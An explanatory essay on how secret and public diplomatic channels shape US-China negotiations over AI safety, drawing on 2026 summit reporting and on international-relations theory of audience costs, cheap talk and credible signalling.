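# Confidential and public channels in AI safety negotiations between rival states

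## The channels and what rival states negotiate about AI

On 19 November 2026, US President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders at a summit in Shenzhen, China, that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of artificial intelligence, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed the same day that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. The two positions are compatible, since a promise between two governments is not global regulation, but Trump stated the first in public and the second in a private meeting.

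In AI safety negotiations, governments or people close to them try to limit the harm that AI systems could do through accident, misuse or military use. Rival states also fear that the other side will use the talks to learn their secrets, slow them down or embarrass them, so it matters who attends and who hears about the talks afterwards. Much of the discussion concerns the United States and China. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief on what experts from the two countries can safely discuss, gives two reasons for this focus: both countries are among the leaders in AI development, and their relations are so strained that any cooperation takes extra effort.

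### The channels

A public statement is a speech, readout, accusation or declaration that domestic and foreign audiences can see. A readout is a government's own summary of a meeting, and it is public even if the meeting was private. In a confidential negotiation, governments withhold what their officials discuss from the public, whether or not the public knows they are meeting. A back channel is a confidential negotiation that bypasses the ordinary negotiators. Leaders often conceal its existence too, sometimes from their own foreign ministries.

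Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. Track one involves only officials, track two involves only private experts, and track 1.5 includes both. Real meetings can be hard to classify. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) describes a meeting on 12 November whose participants came from US political parties and business, and from Chinese government departments, think tanks and universities. That fits track 1.5, though Xinhua does not use the label.

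Mediation can accompany any of these. A third party carries messages, proposes terms or adds inducements, without power to impose a settlement.

### Three things a government can hide

The phrase "secret talks" covers three things that governments can conceal separately: the existence of the talks, what the parties say in them, and what they agree to.

A summit speech is public, but news outlets can still report its wording differently. A News has Trump opposing "globalist" regulation, while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, gives the word as "robust". Opposing "globalist" regulation leaves much more room for strict rules at home or a deal with Beijing than opposing "robust" regulation does.

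When states announce closed talks in advance, they reveal that the talks exist and part of what they will cover. Nine days before Shenzhen, Bessent said in New York that the leaders' meeting would advance a dialogue on "superintelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, which does not imply any level of ability. He also described a planned line for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

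The public record shows only part of what the leaders then agreed. Bessent described a pledge about military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account has Xi calling for coordination to keep AI under human control but describes no specific safety mechanism. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) found that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. The terms of an agreement can therefore stay unclear even when one party is eager to publicize it.

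A back channel on AI that worked as intended would leave no public trace, so this example comes from an older dispute. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general and the president's brother, privately assured the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. The US government kept that part of the settlement from the public for years.

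Expert dialogues usually publish something, but they choose what to disclose. *US China Report 2026* (2026), from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), recommends high-level channels, including for AI-related incidents. A notice in the report says that it reflects only its authors' notes and is not a consensus document, so readers cannot tell which participants would endorse it. In an example of mediated exchange, Algeria carried proposals between the United States and Iran in 1980 and 1981 during the talks over the American hostages in Tehran. The mediation was public but the messages were secret, and the Algerian government published the final terms as declarations.

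| Example | That talks exist | What the parties say | What they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit speech: Trump in Shenzhen, 2026 | Open | Open | Nothing; a speech needs no second party |
| Closed talks announced in advance: Trump and Xi on AI, 2026 | Open | Mostly hidden | Partly open, in accounts that differ |
| Back channel: Kennedy and Dobrynin, 1962 | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden in part for years |
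| Expert dialogue: NCAFP, 2026 | Open | Partly open, through the authors' notes | No official agreement |
| Mediated exchange: United States and Iran through Algeria, 1980–81 | Open | Hidden | Open |

An issue can move from one of these cells to another. In July 2026 a leak turned a private US complaint into a public threat. An unnamed source told Axios that the United States had complained repeatedly in the two countries' trade and economic channel about Chinese measures, and that China's "continued escalations will have consequences" (*Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, 2026). Leaders can also raise an issue privately without reaching an agreement on it. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) recounts that Trump and Vladimir Putin both brought up Ukraine at their three-way meeting with Xi, but the published declaration does not mention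 it.

### What states could negotiate, and why they prefer privacy

Six subjects recur in these negotiations, or plausibly could. In each, the parties have some mix of three reasons for secrecy: to protect information about their capabilities, to protect companies' commercial secrets, and to avoid looking weak.

- Nuclear command, meaning the people, procedures and communications through which a leader orders the use of nuclear weapons. States could promise that a human will always take that decision, and could extend the promise to the warning systems that inform it. Bessent's wording covers "major military actions" and does not single out nuclear ones. To make such a promise convincing, a military would have to disclose something about where it uses AI, and Guest and Williams warn that a country which reveals a weakness in its AI systems shows its rivals what to attack.

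- Misuse by non-state actors, such as criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or terrorists who use it to design weapons. Governments have an obvious common interest here. China's readout of the September 2026 summit has Xi saying that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, as Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reported. The details are still delicate. A delegation that dwells on cyberattacks may lead its counterparts to conclude, rightly or wrongly, that it has seen its own country's systems get better at them. And a precise account of how a company guards its model weights, the internal numbers that encode what a model has learned, would be useful to a thief.

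- Loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways that its operators did not intend and cannot stop. Xi pressed for human control at the White House in September while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). A discussion that went beyond the slogan would need real failures to examine, some of them in unreleased systems, and it is hard to describe such a failure without describing the system. There is also pride. No government will want to be the first to report that it lost control of a model.

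- Testing before release. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models, and here many of the secrets belong to companies. Guest and Williams note that a detailed explanation of an audit might expose a model's architecture or training data. Even the bare fact that a developer has started testing for some dangerous ability can look like evidence that its model may have it.

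- Limits on training, for example a ceiling on compute, the chips and processing that developers use to train or run AI systems. The speech in which Bessent previewed the Shenzhen agenda, as The Straits Times reported it, covered testing, human judgment and incident alerts, and no limit of this kind. To haggle over a ceiling, a state has to hint at how much compute it owns and how badly it needs more. Whoever proposes the ceiling may also seem to be losing. In May, Bessent told CNBC, in *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), that the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". A government that defends mere conversation in those terms would find it awkward to ask in public for a limit.

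- Incident warnings, sent through an incident channel: a standing line on which one government warns or questions another about a serious AI event. A warning about one's own model is a confession, and a question about the other side's model reveals what one's intelligence services have noticed.

Confidential talks serve some of the three motives for secrecy better than others. They spare a leader embarrassment at home and keep technical detail from third countries and commercial competitors, but they do not hide a country's capabilities from its negotiating rival, which most wants to know about them. Former US officials have presented this as a benefit, arguing in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that AI talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can apply the same reasoning to what it would learn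 about Washington's.

Guest and Williams therefore rely on the choice of topics to protect sensitive information in unofficial talks. They say participants may disclose such information deliberately, believing that this builds trust, or accidentally, because the topic cannot be discussed without it. They recommend topics that need no private information, such as published research on AI risks or lessons from national regulation, but acknowledge that conversations about unreleased systems would often be more productive.

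### Four outcomes

Whether closed channels work better than open ones depends on four questions. Do they reduce posturing, which means trying to impress an audience or gain leverage by taking a harder position in public than one would accept? Do they reduce escalation, meaning words or actions that raise the stakes of a dispute or the risk of conflict? Do they produce more agreements? Do those agreements last?

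Rival leaders can be cordial in public while a dispute between their governments escalates, even within the same week. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The leaders still greeted each other with a hug and exchanged praise, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* describes. Conversely, two governments could denounce each other daily and still use an incident channel to stop a malfunction from becoming a crisis.

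Privacy can also shift posturing into public statements rather than remove it. A negotiator can suggest a concession in private and withdraw it without penalty, but the leader may then talk tougher in public to cover for the concession. Trump's two positions of 19 November fit that pattern, but the public record is equally consistent with a president who dislikes regulation and sees no harm in a narrow military pledge.

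Secrecy may make an agreement easier to reach but harder to keep. Hidden terms are easier to accept because nobody at home can object to them. For the same reason, few people will defend them later, and a successor may disown a promise that neither the legislature nor the public ever saw. Publicity exposes a leader to audience costs, the political damage from backing down on a public commitment. That risk can make concessions harder during the bargaining and violations harder afterwards.

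Counting agreements would also be misleading. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen commits them to a dialogue on nuclear risks but sets no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that it would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Such a text may last for decades because it requires so little of the states that issue it.

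Even exchanging information has an uncertain effect on escalation, though people tend to see it as a clear benefit of talking. Guest and Williams compare two mathematical models of a technology race. In one, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the race becomes more dangerous when competitors know more about each other's capabilities. In the other, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, this knowledge increases the danger only when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of finishing first. Both models make strong assumptions, including that AI developers behave as single, calculating actors.

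### Why the record is hard to compare

Comparing the raw success rates of secret talks and public diplomacy mixes the effect of the channel with the difficulty of the dispute, because states do not assign disputes to channels at random. They may choose secrecy for the hardest cases, where any visible concession would be humiliating, and this would make secret talks look less effective than they are. They may also choose it when a bargain is already close and worth protecting, which would make secret talks look more effective than they are.

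Failed secret talks are also likely to stay unknown. If some secret talks succeed and others fail, the success rate among known talks is accurate only if successes and failures come to light equally often. Suppose 30 of 100 secret talks succeed, and historians learn of 80 per cent of the successes but only 20 per cent of the failures. They will count 24 successes and 14 failures, and report a success rate of 63 per cent instead of 30 per cent. The known record can also understate the success rate, since a disappointed party has a motive to leak and a satisfied one may have promised silence.

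Secret bargains also distort the evidence about public channels. While the US promise to remove its missiles from Turkey stayed secret, anyone comparing Cold War crises could have counted the Cuban missile crisis as a success for public firmness. Better evidence comes from following a single dispute through both channels, or from archives that record failures as well as successes, though those archives usually open only decades later.

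## What public statements commit leaders to

Political scientists have a standard explanation of why public firmness might win a crisis. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) argued that leaders who publicly threaten a rival and then back down lose support at home, which is called an audience cost, and that this risk makes the rival take the threat more seriously. Critics dispute almost every step of the argument. Audience costs can also wreck a negotiation, because a leader who has promised voters a very good deal may be unable to sign a fair one.

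### How a public threat could inform a rival

Fearon treats a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give up first. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. It adds to the country's loss from conceding the disputed issue, which would be the same if the leader had conceded quietly on the first day.

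*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) reduces the argument to a simple game. Leader A wants something worth 1 that Leader B holds. A can do nothing or issue an ultimatum, and B can then concede or resist. If B resists, A must fight or back down, so the ultimatum is credible only if A would find backing down worse than war. Suppose A values a war at −0.4, allowing for the chances of winning and losing. If voters would hardly notice a retreat, so that A values backing down at −0.1, A will retreat and B can safely resist. If voters would punish a retreat enough to lower that value to −0.6, A will fight, and B should concede unless it would rather fight than give up the prize.

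Audience costs also help B tell a serious leader from a bluffer. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A is willing to fight. If a leader risks nothing by making a private threat, a bluffer will make one as readily as a serious leader, and B learns nothing from it. But if serious leaders always threaten in public and bluffers do so only one time in five, a public threat should raise B's estimate from 50 per cent to 83 per cent.

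The threat can also change A's own preferences. A leader who began the crisis unwilling to fight may, after threatening war on television, prefer war to the humiliation of backing down. Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed much of the theory of bargaining by threat, compared this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. The move works if the other driver sees it and can still steer. If both leaders commit themselves publicly before either has learned how determined the other is, they can end up in a war over stakes that neither at first thought worth fighting for.

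Fearon argued that once a crisis has begun, the publicly known military balance has no direct effect on who backs down, and the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to do so. He concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states. By this reasoning, public threats from the United States would carry more weight than those from China.

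### Whether leaders, voters and rivals behave this way

The theory applies only to threats clear enough for voters to tell whether the leader carried them out. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) reviewed crises since 1945 and found that leaders rarely make such threats, because they want to keep their options open while they find out how far the other side will go. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders usually warned of unspecified "grave consequences", and those who issued clear ultimatums had almost always already decided to fight.

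The US complaint that Axios reported in July 2026, which warned that China's escalations "will have consequences", is vague in this way. It names no measure, no deadline and no act that would trigger a response, so nobody could later prove that the administration had failed to follow through. Snyder and Borghard note that even after a clearer threat, a leader can claim that the threat didn't cover the rival's action, that a concession elsewhere made a response unnecessary, or that some minor gesture was the response.

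The shortage of real threats also undermines the statistical evidence. Several studies seemed to show that democracies get their way more often in disputes, as Fearon predicted. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, found that the datasets behind those studies contained few threats of any kind. In data collected specifically on coercive threats, democracies succeeded no more often than other states. This counts against Fearon's claim about democracies more than against audience costs in general, since autocrats may face them too. A dictator whose generals or party colleagues could unite to remove him has good reason to avoid looking weak, and foreign governments may be able to see that.

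Snyder and Borghard also doubt that voters punish inconsistency for its own sake. The strongest evidence that they do would be a public that opposed military action before its leader threatened it, but still punished the leader for not following through. They found no clear case of this. Where audience costs did appear, the public had usually wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat, so it is difficult to tell whether people were angry about the broken threat or the soft policy.

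The Fashoda crisis of 1898 shows how hard it is to tell whether public statements are what commit a leader. British and French forces had met on the upper Nile, and the British government published its uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, which persuaded observers that it could no longer retreat. But the British public had been demanding firmness since it first heard of the French advance, and so had hard-liners in the cabinet. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, was inclined to be more flexible, but he would have had trouble conceding even if the government had published nothing.

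A leader who would suffer for retreating gains no leverage unless the rival knows it. In *Audience Costs*, Trachtenberg (2012) examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. According to the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, he chose crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war, and he argued that the theory holds only if the adversary understands how hard retreat would be for a democratic leader. In the Eastern Crisis of 1877–78 between Britain and Russia, he judged that it mattered little whether domestic politics would have stopped Prime Minister Disraeli from pulling back.

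Another reason to doubt Fearon's model is that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to explain its behavior by its character rather than the pressures on it. A government that reads a rival's speeches this way will take a harsh one as proof of hostility, whereas the model assumes it will recognize that the leader has made it harder to back down. That would make public threats less informative and more inflammatory than the model implies. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018), a large study of documents, similarly found that Soviet private statements during the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 influenced White House assessments more than public ones did.

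Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who fear punishment will avoid the threats that might bring it on, so audience costs could shape many crises without historians seeing a leader punished. Snyder and Borghard accept that this biases the historical record but think the reply goes too far, because leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, and historians can study what happens to them. They conclude that the public punished the leader who backed down in the Iran hostage crisis but not in the Suez crisis of 1956, which involved the clearest ultimatum among their cases.

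### What survey experiments have found

Survey experiments avoid this bias because the researcher randomly assigns which respondents read about an empty threat. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) used such experiments to provide the first direct evidence of audience costs. In one experiment, 1,127 American adults read about a country that sent its military to take over a neighbor. In one version the US president stayed out, and in the other he made a verbal threat but did not carry it out. The invasion succeeded in both. Of those who read that the president stayed out, 33 per cent disapproved of how he handled the situation, compared with 49 per cent of those who read about the empty threat. The difference was 16 points (95 per cent interval 10 to 22). Further experiments showed that this penalty for empty threats grows with the level of military escalation.

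The result shows that an empty threat can be unpopular, but not what people dislike about it. The president who made the threat both threatened to use force and broke his word, while the one who stayed out did neither. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) call the design "double-barreled" for this reason, according to the course notes that cover Trachtenberg. If some respondents objected to the threat itself, part of the 16 points is a penalty for belligerence, which a leader would incur even if the threat were sincere.

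Snyder and Borghard add that every survey respondent learns of the broken threat, whereas real news coverage may barely mention it. They also cite an experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz (2009) in which the penalty shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information that justified backing down. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that a leader whose threat has failed must choose between retreat and war, so the penalty for retreat makes a threat credible only if it is large compared with the political penalty for going to war. Tomz had not measured the penalty for war, so Trager and Vavreck ran two survey experiments that recorded presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

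Chinese respondents also disapprove of some empty threats but not all. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had first explicitly threatened to use force. They approved of vague threats even when the government did not act on them. They also viewed restraint more favorably when the government justified it by the prospect of future success.

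In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) studied how Chinese leaders could retreat from a military crisis with Japan over disputed islands, and found that some approaches, such as accepting United Nations mediation, reduced public opposition. The two studies suggest that Beijing can posture without much harm to itself, and that Washington would be wrong to assume that a fierce Chinese statement has ruled out a compromise. They also suggest that a Chinese leader could use a mediator to justify a compromise to the public, whatever the mediator achieves in the talks.

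None of these experiments covered AI. Voters understand what it means to threaten an invader and then do nothing, but they may have no view on whether their government kept a promise about chip exports or model testing, so the penalty for breaking one could be much smaller. It could also be larger if voters have come to see the issue as a sign of national strength.

### How promises to voters block a bargain

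Leaders also make public promises about what they will gain from a negotiation. Suppose an agreement would give two states benefits worth 100 to divide, and no deal is worth 35 to each. If neither leader has made a promise, each state would accept any share above 35, so any split from 36–64 to 64–36 would leave both better off.

Now suppose each leader has publicly promised to get at least 60 and will suffer a political penalty worth 20 for accepting less. An even split gives each leader 50 minus 20, or 30. That is worse than the 35 from having no deal, so both refuse a deal they would otherwise prefer. An uneven split fails too, because each leader needs at least 55 to have 35 left after the penalty, and they cannot both get 55.

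Any penalty above 15, not just one of 20, means that every possible split leaves at least one leader worse off than having no deal. Below 15, an even split would still be better for both leaders than no deal, even though both would incur the penalty for accepting it.

Although these promises are so destructive, a leader may make one because a leader who promises gets a better deal if the other side stays quiet. If only one leader has promised 60, that leader will refuse anything below 55, while the other will still accept 35. If they settle in the middle of the remaining range, the leader who made the promise gets 60 and keeps the promise, and the other gets 40. The table gives the value of each outcome to the first leader and then to the second.

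| | Second leader makes no promise | Second leader promises 60 |
|---|---|---|
| First leader makes no promise | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| First leader promises 60 | 60, 40 | 35, 35 |

With these numbers, a leader who hears the other's promise in time does better to stay quiet and accept 40 than to match it and get 35. Deadlock is most likely when both leaders speak before they know what the other will say, or when each expects the other to give way. *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Leventoğlu and Tarar 2005) models a harsher situation. When the two negotiators face similar penalties, each gains by making a high public demand whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had spoken.

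Tarar and Leventoğlu later applied the idea to crises in which the alternative to agreement is war. In *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2009), leaders use public commitments to gain leverage even when neither side has anything to learn about the other. This strengthens a leader's bargaining position if only one of them does it, but war becomes possible if both do. Tarar and Leventoğlu present this risk as a reason for secret negotiations.

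Secrecy helps most if it comes before leaders make public promises. Leaders who explore a deal privately before telling voters what to expect can settle on 50 each without a penalty. Once both have promised 60, making the talks secret does not remove the penalty, because voters will still see the result. The leaders would then have to hide part of the terms, as Kennedy did with the missiles in Turkey, or find something outside the original 100 that lets each of them claim to have won.

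The historical criticism of audience costs weakens this argument less than it weakens the theory of threats. A public threat works only if the rival government believes that backing down would hurt the leader politically, but a public promise can block a deal if the leader who made it believes that breaking it would do so, even if that belief is wrong. Tomz and three students asked British members of parliament how voters would react in almost the same invasion scenario. Of the 27 asked about a prime minister who made an empty threat, 59 per cent expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15 per cent of the 20 asked about one who stayed out. The samples are small, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 19 to 66 points, but many of these politicians clearly expected voters to penalise an empty threat.

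The members thought dictators could also be punished for backing down. Asked whether a democratic leader or a dictator was more likely to lose power after doing so, 46 per cent chose the democrat, 32 per cent chose the dictator, and the rest saw no difference. Some pointed out that a dictator depends on a strongman image and has nobody to share the blame with. If Chinese leaders see their own position this way, the example of the divided 100 applies to both sides of a US-China negotiation.

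Snyder and Borghard's point about voters is harder to dismiss. If the public cares about the substance of a deal and hardly about consistency, a leader with hawkish voters would lose support for accepting an even split whether or not it broke a promise. Keeping quiet beforehand would then achieve little, and the leader would need to hide the terms or defend the deal persuasively.

Some research suggests that leaders can defend a compromise more easily than they suppose. *The Power of Compromise* (2020) challenges the assumption that compromise damages a leader's reputation and loses public support. In its survey experiments, leaders could limit the damage by proposing the compromise themselves, and in the United States, Republican presidents had more freedom to do so than Democrats. This suggests that Trump would face less political damage if he proposed a compromise on AI than if he appeared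 to accept one under Chinese pressure.

Leaders can also avoid the problem by saying less. Baum (2004) argued in *Going Private* that US presidents often keep a crisis private when the strategic stakes are modest, unless they are confident of winning a fight, because a bad outcome does much more political damage when the public is paying attention. An AI malfunction that did limited harm would fit that description, at least at first.

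Even a remark that promises nothing can narrow a government's options. When Bessent defended the AI talks by saying that the United States was "in the lead", he gave voters a reason to judge any agreement by whether it kept that lead. A limit on training that seemed to let China catch up would fail that test.

### When openness helps

Levy and colleagues (2015) argue in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* that if the public punishes inconsistency, it should punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it, just as it punishes one who abandons a threat. By this logic, a president's public promise never to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons would, unlike a secret one, make it harder to approve such a system later, which could give a rival some reassurance.

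Like a threat, a promise must be clear enough that people can tell when it has been broken. The pledge that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting says that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds arguably takes part, so a government could automate a great deal without clearly breaking the pledge. Voters would also need to find out about a violation, but governments keep most of the relevant military systems secret.

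A friendly public line can reassure a rival even if it contains no promise. Theorists had usually dismissed such talk as uninformative, since a hostile government can sound as cooperative as a peaceful one. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, argue that keeping up the pretense puts a hostile government at a disadvantage. Officials across agencies have to communicate to plan a hostile policy, and outsiders may detect the plan and punish it. The government can reduce that risk by letting fewer people know and monitoring them closely, but the resulting policy is likely to be worse. Some hostile governments will therefore be caught, and others will decide not to pretend.

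A government can infer more from a rival's friendly statements when hostile plans are harder to hide. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that its rival is hostile, and that hostile planning would be discovered 60 per cent of the time. If it discovers none, the chance that the rival is peaceful rises to about 71 per cent. If hostile planning would be discovered only 10 per cent of the time, that chance rises to about 53 per cent. Yoder and Spaniel illustrate their argument with Germany's attempts to reassure other powers in July 1914, in the weeks before the First World War.

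Some AI policies are much harder to hide than others. Export controls on chips require published rules, licenses and the cooperation of many companies, so a government can hardly pursue them in secret. Beijing could learn little from the warm words in Shenzhen that it had not already learned from the new US chip rules. A government could much more easily conceal a small team training a model for military use, so its cooperative public statements are weak evidence about whether such a team exists. Officials in Washington leak to the press, as they did over the July complaint, while the Chinese government controls its media tightly, so silence from Washington is probably more reassuring than silence from Beijing.

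Hostile talk about AI may itself do harm. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if no race were under way, because governments and developers who believe in one have a reason to cut corners on safety and avoid cooperating. They did not test this argument on an audience. A survey experiment like Tomz's could test part of it by showing some respondents a speech about winning the race before asking all of them about an agreement with the rival. This would measure support for cooperation, not escalation. To find out whether race rhetoric makes governments escalate, researchers would have to follow what officials on the other side concluded from the speeches and what they did next.

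## Why a private message can be believed

A leader who backs down from a private threat faces no audience cost, so a rival seems to have no reason to believe the threat. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk because sending it does not in itself leave the sender worse off.

Governments act on each other's private messages. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied through diplomatic channels that it could not guarantee its neutrality, and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. Germany did not publicize this warning or move any troops. Yet according to Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Russia expected Germany to support Austria from then on, and a Russian diplomat said the warning from the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, was why his government abandoned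 the idea of declaring war.

Some political scientists explain such cases by arguing that the sender of a private message does have something to lose, but Shuhei Kurizaki argued that a private threat can work even if the sender doesn't.

### How secrecy makes it easier to concede

In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) pointed out that the government receiving a threat also has a domestic audience, which may punish it for giving in to a foreign demand. A public threat is harder to dismiss as a bluff, but it also makes conceding more humiliating. A private threat is less convincing, but the receiver can give way without anyone at home knowing.

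To simplify the argument, suppose the receiver loses 10 by conceding in private and 16 by conceding in public. If it resists, it loses 20 if the rival is resolute and carries out the threat, and nothing if the rival is bluffing. If the receiver thinks the rival is resolute with probability *p*, it expects to lose 20*p* by resisting. It should concede when that is more than it would lose by conceding, which means when *p* is above 0.5 in private and above 0.8 in public.

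Now suppose the receiver puts *p* at 0.6 before any threat. Any bluffer would make a private threat, so receiving one leaves *p* at 0.6. The receiver concedes anyway, because it would lose 12 on average by resisting and 10 by conceding. If the rival makes the threat in public, and the fear of an audience cost keeps half of the bluffers quiet, *p* rises to 0.75. But the receiver now resists, because it would lose 15 on average by resisting and 16 by conceding. The public threat therefore fails even though it is more believable, and the receiver clashes with a resolute rival three times out of four.

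| | Belief that the rival is resolute | Average cost of resisting | Cost of conceding | Receiver's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private threat | 0.6 | 12 | 10 | Concedes |
| Public threat that half of bluffers would make | 0.75 | 15 | 16 | Resists |
| Public threat that one bluffer in six would make | 0.9 | 18 | 16 | Concedes |

The last row shows that the public threat works if publicity deters enough bluffers to raise the receiver's belief to 0.9. The threat then works whether it is public or private, although the receiver still loses 6 less if it is private. Publicity can be essential if the receiver starts out more skeptical. With an initial belief of 0.4, the receiver would ignore a private threat, since its average loss from resisting would be only 8. If only one bluffer in ten dared to threaten publicly, a public threat would raise the belief to 0.87, and the receiver would concede.

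Kurizaki illustrated the argument with the Alaska-Canada boundary dispute. Britain conducted Canada's foreign policy at the time, and President Theodore Roosevelt let British leaders know privately that he was prepared to enforce the American claim with troops. In 1903 the British member of a joint tribunal sided with the Americans on most points. Canadians were furious, but the British government could describe the outcome as a legal judgment rather than a surrender to Roosevelt.

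The receiver saves those 6 points only if it can hide the concession as well as the threat. Beijing could leave an AI system out of a military command center and few people would ever know that Washington had asked, but a published rule on chip exports is too visible for Washington to lift quietly. The side that made the threat also has to keep silent about its success, which may be hard for a leader facing an election.

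### Reputation for honesty

Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, argued that governments often tell the truth in private because they want rivals to believe them next time. She modeled diplomacy as cheap talk in a repeated game where states care much more about the issue in some disputes than in others. A state caught bluffing has more trouble communicating afterwards and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future.

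Suppose a successful bluff would gain a government 10, and the rival calls four bluffs in ten. A bluff then gains 6 on average, minus four-tenths of what the government loses when its rivals stop believing it. If the full loss is more than 15, the government should threaten only over issues it would fight for. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) describes Sartori's example of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. If President Lyndon Johnson had threatened to defend Czechoslovakia without meaning it, the United States could have acquired a reputation for bluffing and made its commitment to Berlin less believable.

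Scholars disagree about how much reputations matter. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, examined a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a country's reputation is not worth fighting for. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) reports statistical tests in which a state's past actions were closely connected to whether others later started disputes with it. But evidence that rivals remember weakness does not show that they remember lies, because a government that openly says it will not fight, and then does not, can get a reputation for weakness while being honest.

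Secrecy also limits who can punish a liar. If Washington bluffs Beijing in a closed meeting, Beijing will remember, but other governments may never hear of it. This limit matters less between two states that expect to deal with each other for decades, as long as the officials who remember the lie stay in office or leave good records.

### The risk to the wider relationship

Trager explained the German warning of 1876 differently. Bismarck worried more about what Russia would do if it believed him than about his reputation for honesty. Russia could look for other allies, build up its forces or work against Germany elsewhere. A German government that cared little about Austria would not have risked these reactions, so the Russians could infer that Germany cared a lot.

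A private threat is still cheap talk in the technical sense, because sending it does the sender no direct harm. The risk comes from the receiver's reaction. Suppose the threat has a 50% chance of winning the disputed point and a 50% chance of damaging relations, which would be a loss of 10. A government that values the point at 30 gains 10 on average by making the threat. A government that values it at 8 loses 1 on average and is better off saying nothing. The receiver can therefore take the threat seriously even though nobody else has heard it.

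In simulations of Trager's model, this kind of communication made conflict less likely. But in the model, a government could also start a war by keeping quiet. If it is determined to fight and thinks its rival does not realize this, a warning would give the rival time to prepare. The government may prefer to say nothing and catch the rival off guard, even though the rival would sometimes have given way if it had known. A private channel does not help here, because the government has a reason not to use it.

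Talks that cover several issues give governments another way to be believed. At their meeting in Vienna in 1961, President John F. Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, "We are not now talking about Laos". He wanted to convince Khrushchev that the United States would not make concessions over Berlin. Trager argued that a government's threat over one issue can be more convincing if it admits that another issue matters less. In one example, a state thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival would fight over the first of two issues. If the rival says it will fight over the first but not the second, the state becomes certain that the rival would fight over the first.

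In Trager's example, a government that cares strongly about only one issue does worse by exaggerating, because if it claims it will fight over both, it risks getting neither. If it admits that it cares strongly about only one, its expected payoff is 45. If it claims to care strongly about both, it has a 64 per cent chance of getting everything it asked for, worth 50, and a 36 per cent chance of a war worth 20, for an expected payoff of about 39.

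In an AI negotiation, a government that insisted on human control of nuclear launches but admitted it could live without limits on training would be more convincing about nuclear launches than one that called every item essential. Its rival would also learn that it could safely refuse the limits on training.

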